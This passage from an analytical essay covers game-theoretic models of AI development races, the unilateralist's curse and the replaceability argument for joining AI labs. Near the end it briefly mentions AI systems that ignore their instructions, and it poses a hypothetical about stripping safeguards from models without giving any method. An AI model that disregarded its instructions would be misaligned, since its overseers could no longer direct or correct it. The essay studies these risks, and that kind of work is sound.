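or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Teams take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or dislike them more. They take more precautions when μ is large, because a shortcut then makes little difference to who wins.

Now suppose that every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake it by being Δ less careful. To make overtaking not worth the risk, the leader has to lower its safety level to Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and there is a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader took more precautions, the second team could overtake it and still have some chance of building an AI that works.

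When μ is 2, the gap in capability between the best and worst possible teams counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
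| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In each of these cases the most capable team wins, as it would have if all the teams had taken full precautions. Each team cuts corners only because the others would overtake it if it didn't.

Knowing more about their own and each other's capabilities makes the teams less safe. A team that knows nothing about its position might well be the strongest, so it has a lot to lose by taking risks. A team that knows it is weak has less reason to be careful, because it would probably lose anyway. When all the capabilities are public, even a strong team takes risks if it can see a rival close behind.

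This result depends on the details of the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises later work which found that making capabilities public usually lowers the risk, except when the rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. So the original model isn't a good enough reason to keep AI progress secret. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

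Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of a large group. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. In most other cases fewer teams are safer, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge.

Another option is to help the most careful team win. In the model that Jensen and colleagues use, teams divide their computing power between safety and performance. A large enough subsidy to one team makes disaster very unlikely, because nobody else can keep up and the team can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can have the opposite effect, because the team may spend it on performance and the race stays close. Subsidising a team that is only slightly more careful than its rival often makes the outcome more dangerous.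 This should worry a researcher who joins the slightly more careful of two laboratories hoping to make the race safer.

### When teams copy whoever is winning

Armstrong and colleagues assume each team works out its best response to the others, whereas Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume teams copy whoever is doing well. In their model, an unsafe team works *s* times as fast as a safe one, but has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything a team can earn along the way.

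Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work but has a 60% chance of ending in disaster. If the prize is worth 1 per unit of time to a team working safely, it is worth 1.5 to an unsafe team, which can win it in two thirds of the time. The unsafe team has a 40% chance of avoiding disaster and keeping the prize, so it gains 0.6 per unit of time on average.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
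|---|---|---|
| A safe team gets | 0.5 | 0 |
| An unsafe team gets | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two unsafe teams get 0.3 each when they could have had 0.5.

More generally, two safe teams get 1/2 each, while two unsafe teams get (1 − *p*)*s*/2. So the teams are better off if they are all safe when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

That doesn't mean safe work will spread. Whether it does depends roughly on which kind of team earns more when half of its rivals are safe and half are unsafe. Adding up the rows of the table, a safe team gets 1/2 + 0 and an unsafe one gets (1 − *p*)(*s* + *s*/2). Safe work tends to take over only when

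*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe work spreads, and the teams gain more from its speed than they lose from disasters. Above 78%, the danger is so great that safe work spreads without any regulation. In between, unsafe work spreads even though it leaves the teams worse off.

The problem changes within that range. Up to a risk of 67%, a team does better by being unsafe even if its rival is safe. At 70%, an unsafe team would get only 0.45 against a safe rival, less than the 0.5 it would get by being safe. A team that trusted its rival to be safe would then have no reason to be unsafe, so teams might need only some assurance that the other will be safe. At lower risks, they would need a penalty or an enforceable agreement.

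With five teams instead of two, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the others. The lower threshold stays at 33%.

The analysis so far assumes that a disaster harms only the team that caused it. Han and colleagues also consider disasters that wipe out the gains of safe rivals. In a short race, this leaves both thresholds unchanged, because a safe team with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has almost no other gains to lose.

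In a long race, teams make most of their gains along the way, and it matters whether a disaster hits both teams. Suppose each period's market is worth 4, and precautions cost each team 1. Two safe teams earn 1 each, while two unsafe teams earn 2 each unless disaster strikes, so safety pays better only if the risk is above 50%. But a team that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move tends to drive out unsafe teams once the risk is above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, teams therefore take precautions even though they would earn more without them. If a disaster wipes out both teams' gains, the 25% threshold rises to 50% and this excess caution disappears, because starting out safe no longer protects a team from a disaster its rival causes.

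This may be a reasonable description of a scandal that ruins an industry, but not of an AI that kills people, which could also kill a safe team that has lost the race. Suppose a disaster in the short race does every team harm equal to ten times the value of the prize, whoever causes it. The teams are then better off being safe once the risk is above about 2%, and safe work spreads by itself above about 10%. Both thresholds are much lower than before, but between them unsafe work still spreads and everyone is worse off.

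Han and colleagues count only what happens to the teams. If we also counted the harm to billions of outsiders, the 2% threshold would fall almost to zero. The 10% threshold wouldn't move, because outsiders' losses don't affect which teams prosper and get copied. At the lowest risks, then, competition would benefit the teams while badly harming everyone else.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) presents a follow-up model in which safe teams can slow down unsafe rivals or speed up other safe teams, but doing either slows their own progress. Punishing unsafe teams can be effective, but when the risk is low it can also hold back work worth doing. Rewarding safe teams avoids this problem.

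### The most reckless competitor

In the models so far, one winner usually takes the whole prize, and adding teams usually makes things worse. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different conclusion about the number of teams. In his model, every developer has its own AI and decides how much freedom to give it. An AI with more freedom is more powerful and wins its developer a larger share of the market. But some level of freedom leads to catastrophe for everyone, and nobody knows what that level is.

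The risk depends only on the developer that gives its AI the most freedom. Any more cautious developer could give its AI the same freedom and gain customers without adding any danger, so they all end up equally reckless. The level they settle on depends on the developer that cares most about winning, because it is the first to be tempted to go further. With equal AIs, they divide the market exactly as they would have if they had all been careful.

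Let *v* be the value of winning to the keenest developer, as a fraction of what a catastrophe would cost it, and let *a* measure how much a stronger AI helps. If the risk rises in proportion to an AI's freedom, the safest stable outcome for *N* developers has a chance of catastrophe of

1 / [1 + (*N*²/(*N* − 1)) × (1 + *v*/*N*)/(*av*)].

Suppose the benefit of winning is only a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, so *v* is 0.1. A developer whose AI is 10% stronger than its only rival's gets 57% of the market when *a* is 3 and 95% when *a* is 30.

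| Developers | Risk if a 10% stronger AI gets 57% | Risk if a 10% stronger AI gets 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

A developer with no rivals would take no risk. With two developers, the risk can be very high even when both fear a catastrophe ten times as much as they want to win. Additional developers reduce the risk, because in a larger group each has less to gain from being slightly ahead. These are the best of the stable outcomes. In another, nobody takes precautions, because one developer's precautions make nobody safer if the others take none.

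The reassuring result about larger groups assumes that the newcomers are no keener to win than the developers already there. Suppose one of ten developers values winning half as much as avoiding a catastrophe. The risk in the left-hand column then rises from 3% to 11%, which is higher than the risk with two ordinary developers. A larger group is more likely to include someone this keen to win, so it isn't clear that more competitors would make AI safer in practice.

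### Whether AI is an arms race

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, doubts that developers are in this position at all. In her version of an arms race, two players each decide whether to build weapons. Building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes the other's wealth, which is worth 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma too. Then she changes the game so that if anyone builds, there is some chance that everybody loses 10. If that chance is 50%, the average payoffs are:

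| | Rival waits | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

A player who builds alone gives up 1 and is as likely to lose 10 as to gain 10, so she does better to wait if her rival waits. If her rival builds, she does better to build too.

With these payoffs, the game is an ordinary arms race when the chance of catastrophe is below 45%. From 45% to 90%, each player wants to wait if the other will, but not alone. Above 90%, neither should build, whatever the other does. The calls that AI developers made in 2026 for a joint slowdown would make most sense in the middle range.

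Few people think the risk is as high as 45%. But Grace chose her numbers for illustration, and most people would consider extinction much worse than losing a race. If it is ten times as bad, so that everyone loses 100 in a catastrophe, a player whose rival waits should also wait once the risk exceeds about 8%. The two median answers from the survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier were 5% and 10%, one below that threshold and one above it.

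In Grace's game, a second AI adds no danger, so once a player's rival has built one, she may as well build her own unless the risk is over 90%, however bad extinction would be. If each AI instead carried a separate risk, and extinction counted as a loss of 100, she should wait at any risk above about 9%, even if her rival went ahead. Her best choice therefore depends heavily on whether another AI project mainly adds to the danger or mainly affects who wins.

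The case for racing also depends on whether safety work helps rivals. Grace describes a player whose rival puts all its effort into speed but can use half of the player's safety work. An unsafe AI has a 7% chance of destroying the world and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Even with a safe AI, the rival would spoil the outcome 5% of the time. If the player also puts all her effort into speed, nobody does any safety work, and the combined risk stays at 14%. If she works only on safety, she is sure to lose, but the combined risk from the rival's AI falls to about 7%. She does better by losing, even after adding the rival's chance of spoiling a good outcome.

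That example would not hold if the rival ignored her safety work, or if the rival's victory would be a catastrophe for her. Grace's essay for Time gives a longer list of factors that determine whether racing is worthwhile, including how much a slower pace improves safety and how others respond. She compares the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but one person might run because he thinks Bob is about to run and that he himself would run more carefully.

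Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that people can race when it isn't in their interest, so the companies' racing doesn't show that it benefits them. She imagines rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city can't infer what is inside from the other cities' haste.

Grace's game is a good reply to anyone who treats the existence of a race as proof that racing is rational, but it doesn't show that a cautious developer can ignore the others. Suppose one developer puts the risk of extinction at 2% and another puts it at 30%, and both think extinction is ten times as bad as losing the race. In the game, the optimist builds AI regardless of what others do. The pessimist would prefer that nobody build it, but if she expects the optimist to go ahead, she builds too, unless she thinks a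 second AI would add to the danger.

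## The case that well-meaning researchers still go ahead too often

An optimist who builds AI over everyone else's objections need not be selfish or worried about losing a race. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that people who all want what is best for everyone will still act too often if any one of them can act alone. Everyone makes mistakes in judging a project, and if one person's approval is enough, the decision falls to whoever overestimates it most. This is the unilateralist's curse mentioned earlier, named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value and pays too much.

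One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who in 1859 brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting and reportedly said they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

### Five researchers and one method

Suppose five researchers in different laboratories have each discovered the same cheap way to strip the safeguards from AI models. Publishing the method would help developers fix the weakness but also help criminals. Each researcher will publish if she thinks publishing would do more good than harm.

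In the model, publication has a true value *V*, which nobody knows. Each researcher's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent. Write *F*(*x*) for the chance that an error is less than *x*. If *V* is negative, a researcher wrongly approves of publication when her error is larger than −*V*, which has a probability of

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*).

The chance that at least one of *N* researchers makes this mistake is

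1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each researcher then has a 16% chance of approving.

| Researchers who could publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

None of these researchers is biased, and each is right 84% of the time. The group still does badly because one mistake is enough.

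If publication were worth +1 instead, having several researchers would help. A single researcher would wrongly keep the method secret 16% of the time, but the chance that all five would do so is about one in 10,000.

The result depends on how large the harm is compared with people's errors. If *V* were −3, the chance that any of the five would publish would be less than 1%, because the harm would be obvious to nearly everyone. If the typical error were also three times as large, the chance would return to 58%. So the curse is worst when a project is hard to judge. The wide spread in estimates of the extinction risk from AI suggests that some people's errors are very large.

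### When researchers share a mistake

Real researchers read the same papers and rely on the same tests, so their errors are not independent. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledge this but leave it out of their calculations.

Suppose half of the variance in the researchers' errors comes from evidence they all share, such as a misleading safety test, and the other half is specific to each researcher. The chance that at least one of the five publishes the harmful method then falls from 58% to 41%. If they share the whole error, they all reach the same conclusion, and the chance falls to 16%, the same as for a single researcher.

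| | Any one can publish | Majority vote decides |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 58% | 3% |
| Half of the variance shared | 41% | 11% |
| Entire error shared | 16% | 16% |

Shared evidence therefore weakens the curse, but it also makes voting, the most obvious remedy, less effective. Voting works because some people's mistakes cancel out other people's, which can't happen if everyone makes the same mistake. If AI researchers as a whole underestimate a danger, polling more of them won't help much.

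Sharing independently gathered evidence has the opposite effect. If the five researchers in the original example shared their estimates and acted on the average, they would have only about a 1% chance of publishing the harmful method.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which says that someone who wants to serve the common good and can act alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They describe three ways to follow it, which are talking to the others, adjusting one's beliefs, and deferring to the group.

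A researcher could consult the other four before publishing. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, illustrates how much outside criticism could help. If ten organisations each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful plan, the chance that none of them approves it is only 35%. If internal and external reviews cut each organisation's error rate to 3%, that chance rises to 74%.

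But our researcher may not know who else has discovered the method, and asking around could spread it. Even if she finds the others and they share everything they know, they may still disagree.

A researcher could instead adjust her beliefs without talking to anyone. Her choice makes no difference if someone else is going to publish anyway, so she should ask what publication would be worth if none of the others wanted to publish. Their reluctance would be evidence that she is too optimistic. A sensible bidder in an auction similarly bids less than her estimate of the item's worth.

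Bostrom and colleagues work out how cautious a researcher should be when the true values of such projects are themselves normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two researchers, each should publish only if her estimate is above 0.54. With four, the threshold is about 1. If four researchers followed this rule, the chance that any of them would publish a method worth −1 would fall from 50% to 9%, but they would publish a method worth +1 only 94% of the time instead of almost always.

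### Whether rational people escape the curse

The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* objects that the famous result applies only to people who ignore what others' silence implies. Suppose that half of all such methods are worth publishing, that a mistake either way is equally bad, and that each of five researchers has evidence that is right 75% of the time. A researcher whose evidence is favourable might expect the other four to publish if theirs is too. If they all stay silent, she has one favourable piece of evidence and can infer four unfavourable ones. The chance that publication is good is then

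1 / (1 + 3³) = 1/28,

or about 4%, so she should stay silent.

But the others can reason in the same way. If everyone stays silent whatever their evidence, she learns nothing from their silence and should go back to trusting her own evidence. One solution is for each researcher with favourable evidence to publish with a probability of 43%. The others' silence then lowers her confidence from 75% to exactly 50%, so she has no reason to prefer publishing or staying silent.

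| How the five researchers decide | They publish a harmful method | They withhold a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own evidence | 76% | 0.1% |
| Each with favourable evidence publishes 43% of the time | 43% | 14% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 10% | 10% |

Being rational helps, but in this example the five would make fewer mistakes overall if they let one of them decide. Even with a very large number of rational researchers, there would be a 42% chance that someone would publish a harmful method and a 19% chance that nobody would publish a good one. So the objection is correct about the original model, but there is still a case for coordination.

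Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could do these calculations in practice. A researcher would have to estimate how many others could publish, how good their evidence is and how they reason. But she can still apply the argument roughly by demanding stronger evidence than usual before acting when many others could have acted and none has.

### Deferring to the group

The remaining option is to follow the group's decision even when one disagrees with it. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". To show how simple the procedure can be, they imagine a rule that only the tallest person may decide. In the original example, this rule would cut the chance of publishing the harmful method from 58% to 16%, because only one person's mistake could cause harm. A majority vote would cut it to 3%.

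Instead of organising a vote, a researcher might be able to follow an existing procedure, such as the screening that a group of scientific journals introduced after two studies that some people thought could help in making biological weapons. If no suitable procedure exists, researchers can create one. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They resumed it after agreeing on safety guidelines at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California.

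If the researcher can't contact the others, she can imagine how they would vote and publish only if she thinks most would approve. This works less well if she overestimates how many people agree with her, which optimists may be especially likely to do.

It is also unclear who should have a vote. A vote among AI developers would favour going ahead, because it would leave out people who decided the technology was too dangerous and never learned to build it. It would also leave out the billions of people at risk. But outsiders can't vote on whether to publish a secret method unless somebody tells them what it is. The researcher could imagine how they would vote if they knew, but she would be guessing at the views of people unlike herself.

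The 2013 version of the paper adds the worry that the principle could help powerful groups act together against everyone else. Criminals who run a cartel might all believe that they serve the common good, and society would be better off if any one of them felt free to break with the rest. Similarly, employees who know that their AI company is hiding a danger might never warn the public if they deferred to a majority of their colleagues.

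### When one person can say no

Requiring everyone's agreement causes the opposite problem. If a single objection can stop a project, the most pessimistic person decides, and blocks good projects too often. Bostrom and colleagues include this veto problem in the unilateralist's curse. They mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block most resolutions, though national interest presumably explains some of the vetoes.

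The number of researchers who must agree before a project goes ahead can range from one (unilateral action) to all of them (unanimity). The figures below compare a project worth −1 with one worth +1, using the earlier example of five researchers with independent, normally distributed errors.

| Approvals needed | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
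| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

Requiring one colleague's approval removes more than two thirds of the danger and hardly ever stops a good project. If a harmful project would do much more harm than a good one would do good, it makes sense to require more approvals, even though this will stop more good projects.

This symmetry makes it risky to use the curse as a general argument for inaction. A researcher who wants to publish a warning about a dangerous AI system could be too optimistic about the benefits, but a manager who can block it could be too pessimistic.

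A joint pause in AI development also needs every capable developer to take part. A developer that wrongly thinks the pause would do more harm than good can spoil it by refusing to join. Refusing is both a veto of the pause and a unilateral decision to build AI, and in either case the developer most optimistic about AI decides.

### Developers who trust only themselves

In the original model, it makes no difference who carries out the project, but AI developers often think it matters a great deal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes developers who each believe their rivals' safety measures are worse than their own, so they hurry to build very capable AI first. Together they make a disaster more likely, even though they may sincerely want to prevent one.

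The paper calls this a unilateralist's curse, which stretches the original definition because the developers are judging different projects, and one project might be safer than the others. But there is a similar selection effect, because a developer that overestimates its own safety measures will be especially eager to go first. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* adds that less reliable people are more likely to act when they shouldn't, and are also likely to make more mistakes carrying out the plan. The most eager developer may therefore be more dangerous than a typical one.

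### Whether history favours the people who acted alone

Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might be worse off if everyone had followed their principle throughout history. The 2013 version of their paper gives the example of Galileo, who under the principle perhaps should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun. The 2016 version keeps another example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, even though most people with access to them presumably thought that nobody should.

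Hornbein (2020) goes further in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, arguing that people already have strong reasons not to act alone, such as loyalty to friends, fear of punishment, and the difficulty of finding a better way of doing things. His examples of beneficial unilateralists include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. He thinks a general rule in favour of conformity would slow progress in most areas.

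A reader pointed out in reply to Hornbein that many of these examples don't fit the model. The model describes people who share a goal but disagree about how to achieve it, whereas Tubman and the slaveholders had different goals. Hornbein also mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Petrov's judgment helped to prevent a disastrous action, so his case could equally support giving more people the power to stop such actions.

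The historical record may also be misleading, as people may remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones. Some cases are also hard to judge even now. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb, and at first he told nobody. After war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on such a bomb, and this led to the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

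A more serious reply is that acting alone did do more good than harm, but because people were too timid. Suppose our five researchers are all timid, each underestimating the value of publication by 1 on average. If any one of them can publish, they publish 97% of the methods worth +1 and 11% of those worth −1. A majority vote would stop nearly all the harmful methods but also half of the good ones. If good and harmful methods are equally common, the group does better by letting anyone publish. Without the timidity, a majority vote would be better unless at least about 95% of the methods were good.

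The 2013 version offers luck as another explanation. Perhaps people in the past took unreasonable risks with science and technology that happened to pay off. Their many successes would not be strong evidence against this if they all depended on a single fact, such as that new knowledge tends to be useful, because they would then be more like one large bet than thousands of separate ones.

These explanations have different implications for AI. If earlier mavericks were lucky, AI researchers should still be cautious. If mavericks were useful because everyone else was too timid, how cautious AI researchers should be depends on whether they are too timid now. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that scientists have become much less timid, since they win prizes for being original and first. Few people would call companies racing to build more powerful AI too timid, although their employees may still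 be afraid to criticise them.

Hornbein accepts that some areas, including weapons technology, need special caution. He thinks the dangers there are widely understood, and that well-meaning people acting alone add little to them. That is less true of AI, because experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and some of the best-informed are building it.

### Whether institutions already solve the problem

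Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often prevent the harm. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for further testing, even if she may be too optimistic, because the later tests are there to catch dangerous drugs. Society also benefits from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think are worthless. Most of these ideas fail, but a few succeed, and the entrepreneurs themselves bear much of the loss from the failures.

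This reply works when somebody can catch a mistake before it does much harm, but nobody can make the criminals forget our researcher's method once she has published it.

Armstrong says the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, for areas with weak regulation, and for new technologies. Estimates of the risk of rare disasters vary more because institutions have little experience of them and people have to rely on theoretical models. He gave future AI as an example of all three problems, though in 2016 he explicitly excluded the AI of the time. Some American states have since passed laws on the most powerful models, but these are not equivalent to drug trials for medicines.

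### How people behave in experiments

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested the theory in eight experiments with 1,518 people. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges considered imaginary scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. On balance, people acted too often. They often went ahead when their own evidence made action look only slightly better than inaction, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked the idea of being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes stopped them from doing things that seemed worthwhile.

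Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation, recreates one of the games. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each player privately receives a clue that points to one of the boxes, along with the probability that the clue is right. She decides how strong a clue she needs before insisting on B.

Baldava used the data from the experiment to derive formulas for the players' behaviour. In a group of three playing for one cent, people needed a clue that was about 76% reliable, very close to the theoretical best of 75%. With a dollar at stake, they needed about 80%, which is slightly too cautious. But people hardly adjusted to the size of the group. In a group of forty playing for one cent, the formulas predict that people would need about 77%, when the best would be 96%. If all forty used 77%, somebody would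 insist on box B in about 90% of the rounds in which the prize was in box A, compared with about 5% if they all used 96%.

Lewis and colleagues also found that when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, fear of responsibility reduced the tendency to act too often. This is mildly encouraging for decisions that only a few leading AI companies can make, but less so for those that thousands of researchers can make. Even at a leading company, a developer who believes a rival would soon do the same may not feel solely responsible. AI researchers took part in the study, but answering a question about an imaginary case is easier than giving up a project after years of work.

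Auction experiments suggest that people make this kind of mistake because they don't think about what other people's decisions reveal. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports average bids from an experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, in which buyers made offers to sellers who knew more about the item's value. In a version where buyers tend to overpay, the average bid was 3.78, while the theoretical best was about 3. In another version, where the same kind of mistake should make buyers bid too little, they bid 0.74 on average when the best was about 1. When neither problem was present, they bid almost exactly the right amount.

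*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a study of US federal auctions in which companies bid quite rationally, and a jury experiment in which individuals took some account of what other jurors' votes implied. Experience may help companies bid rationally, because those that bid regularly can learn from having paid too much. A developer that wrongly released an AI capable of causing extinction would have no chance to learn from the mistake.

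## The case for judging only the difference one researcher makes

A researcher who thinks a project is too dangerous may still doubt that turning it down would achieve anything. If somebody else would do the same work, her refusal would not reduce the danger, and she would lose the chance to reduce it from inside the project. On this view, only the difference she makes counts, so a danger that would exist with or without her gives her no reason to refuse, however large it is.

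### George's job offer

The best-known example comes from a critic of this way of thinking, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. He has poor health and small children, and his wife's job strains the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who would push the research along faster.

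If only the difference he makes matters, George should accept the job, because his family gains and the weapons research slows down. Williams thought utilitarians, who judge acts by their effect on overall wellbeing, had to find this answer obvious, whereas many other people would doubt that it was even right. He held that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", and that a theory leaves no room for George's integrity if it treats his own weapons research and another man's as interchangeable causes of an outcome.

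Williams thought consequences mattered. In his other example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and if he refuses, a soldier will shoot all twenty. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. He objected to treating the question as easy, and to the idea that Jim's refusal would make the soldier kill anyone.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), William MacAskill defends taking some controversial jobs. He imagines Sophie, who could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company and give much of her salary to charity. Somebody else would do the job if she didn't, so her decision adds no carbon dioxide, but her donations help people who would otherwise get nothing. MacAskill argues that the people most at risk from climate change would want her to take the job if they understood the situation.

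MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that George has a reason of integrity to refuse, but he thinks many people in similar positions have no such reason. Some are young and have no settled convictions about the industry. Others oppose an industry only because it does harm, and they misunderstand their own convictions if they refuse a job that would let them reduce the harm. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

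MacAskill's other historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. An AI researcher who does her best to make models more powerful isn't following his example, and a company would probably fire one who did. MacAskill also excludes some jobs, such as hit man or concentration camp guard, partly because the moral reasons against them are much stronger. His paper doesn't discuss AI, and people who think AI may kill everyone could reasonably disagree about whether developing it is one of the excluded jobs.

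### What the substitute would have done

Write *r* for the chance that somebody else takes the job if the researcher refuses, *W* for the full effect of her work, and *S* for the effect of the substitute's work. The difference she makes by joining is

(1 − *r*) × *W* + *r* × (*W* − *S*),

which simplifies to *W* − *rS*. In one of MacAskill's examples, Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity worker and her substitute would save nine. If the charity is certain to find the substitute, she saves only one extra life a week. If there is an even chance that the post would stay empty, she saves 5.5.

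The same formula works for harm. Suppose a substitute at an AI company would add ten in a million to the chance that everyone dies, and the company has a 90% chance of finding one. If a candidate refuses the job, the expected added risk is nine in a million. One candidate would do as much work as the substitute but much more carefully, and would add only six in a million. Another would add 20% less risk per piece of work but do 50% more work, so she would add twelve in a million.

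| | Risk she adds if she joins | Expected risk if she refuses | Effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much more careful, equally productive | 6 in a million | 9 in a million | 24,000 fewer expected deaths |
| Slightly more careful, much more productive | 12 in a million | 9 in a million | 24,000 more expected deaths |

If there is a 90% chance that someone else would do the job, a researcher who takes it reduces the risk only if her work does less than 90% as much harm as the substitute's. The second candidate would therefore make things worse by joining, even though she could truthfully say that she is more careful than her likely substitute. She is also the candidate a company would rather hire.

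The formula leaves out what happens to the substitute. The person the first candidate displaces takes another job, which displaces someone else, and so on down a chain. Todd (2012) calls this the iteration effect in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* If the substitute has an even chance of taking a job at a rival company that would otherwise go unfilled, and would do just as much harm there, this adds 4.5 in a million to the risk. Her decision to join then raises the risk by 1.5 in a million instead of lowering it by three.

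The formula also assumes that she would do nothing useful if she refused. If she could lower the risk by five in a million through policy work, she should do that, even though joining the company would also help.

### Joe Carlsmith joins Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, where he worked largely on how AI might destroy humanity. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Forethought's short biography, *Joe Carlsmith*, lists this as his current work. His long post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains why he moved.

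Much of the post reads like an argument against going to Anthropic. Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology will destroy humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic itself will play an important part in a catastrophe. He believes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, and he doesn't think any developer has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. The most promising plan he knows of relies on luck, or on having weaker AI systems solve the problem quickly. In his view, the medical and economic benefits of AI don't currently justify the danger, and even a selfish person would probably do better to wait a few years. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company build superintelligence yet.

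Carlsmith thinks the only workable justification for trying to build dangerous AI is that someone else might do so anyway. So he compares the world with Anthropic to the world without it. A leading AI company can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, publish safety research, set good standards for the industry and support regulation. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that they probably outweigh its part in speeding up the race. He is less sure of this than he would like to be. He admits that the comparison should include what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company didn't exist, and he distrusts arguments that rely on the company making crippling commercial sacrifices.

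Carlsmith thinks he might be right to work at Anthropic even if it did more harm than good. He accepts that an employee normally strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful one is usually harmful. But a particular job can counteract the harm, and he believes some safety researchers have such jobs. He doesn't try to settle when this makes joining morally permissible, or how much it matters that his choice may be linked to the choices of people who think like him.

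Carlsmith's own job might not be one of the most useful, because most of the risk may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, and better instructions would do little about those. He takes this objection seriously, but he also sees some danger in systems that follow badly chosen instructions, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. He thinks his background suits him to the work and that he will learn a lot by seeing an AI company up close. If he decides he has made a mistake, he intends to say so and leave.

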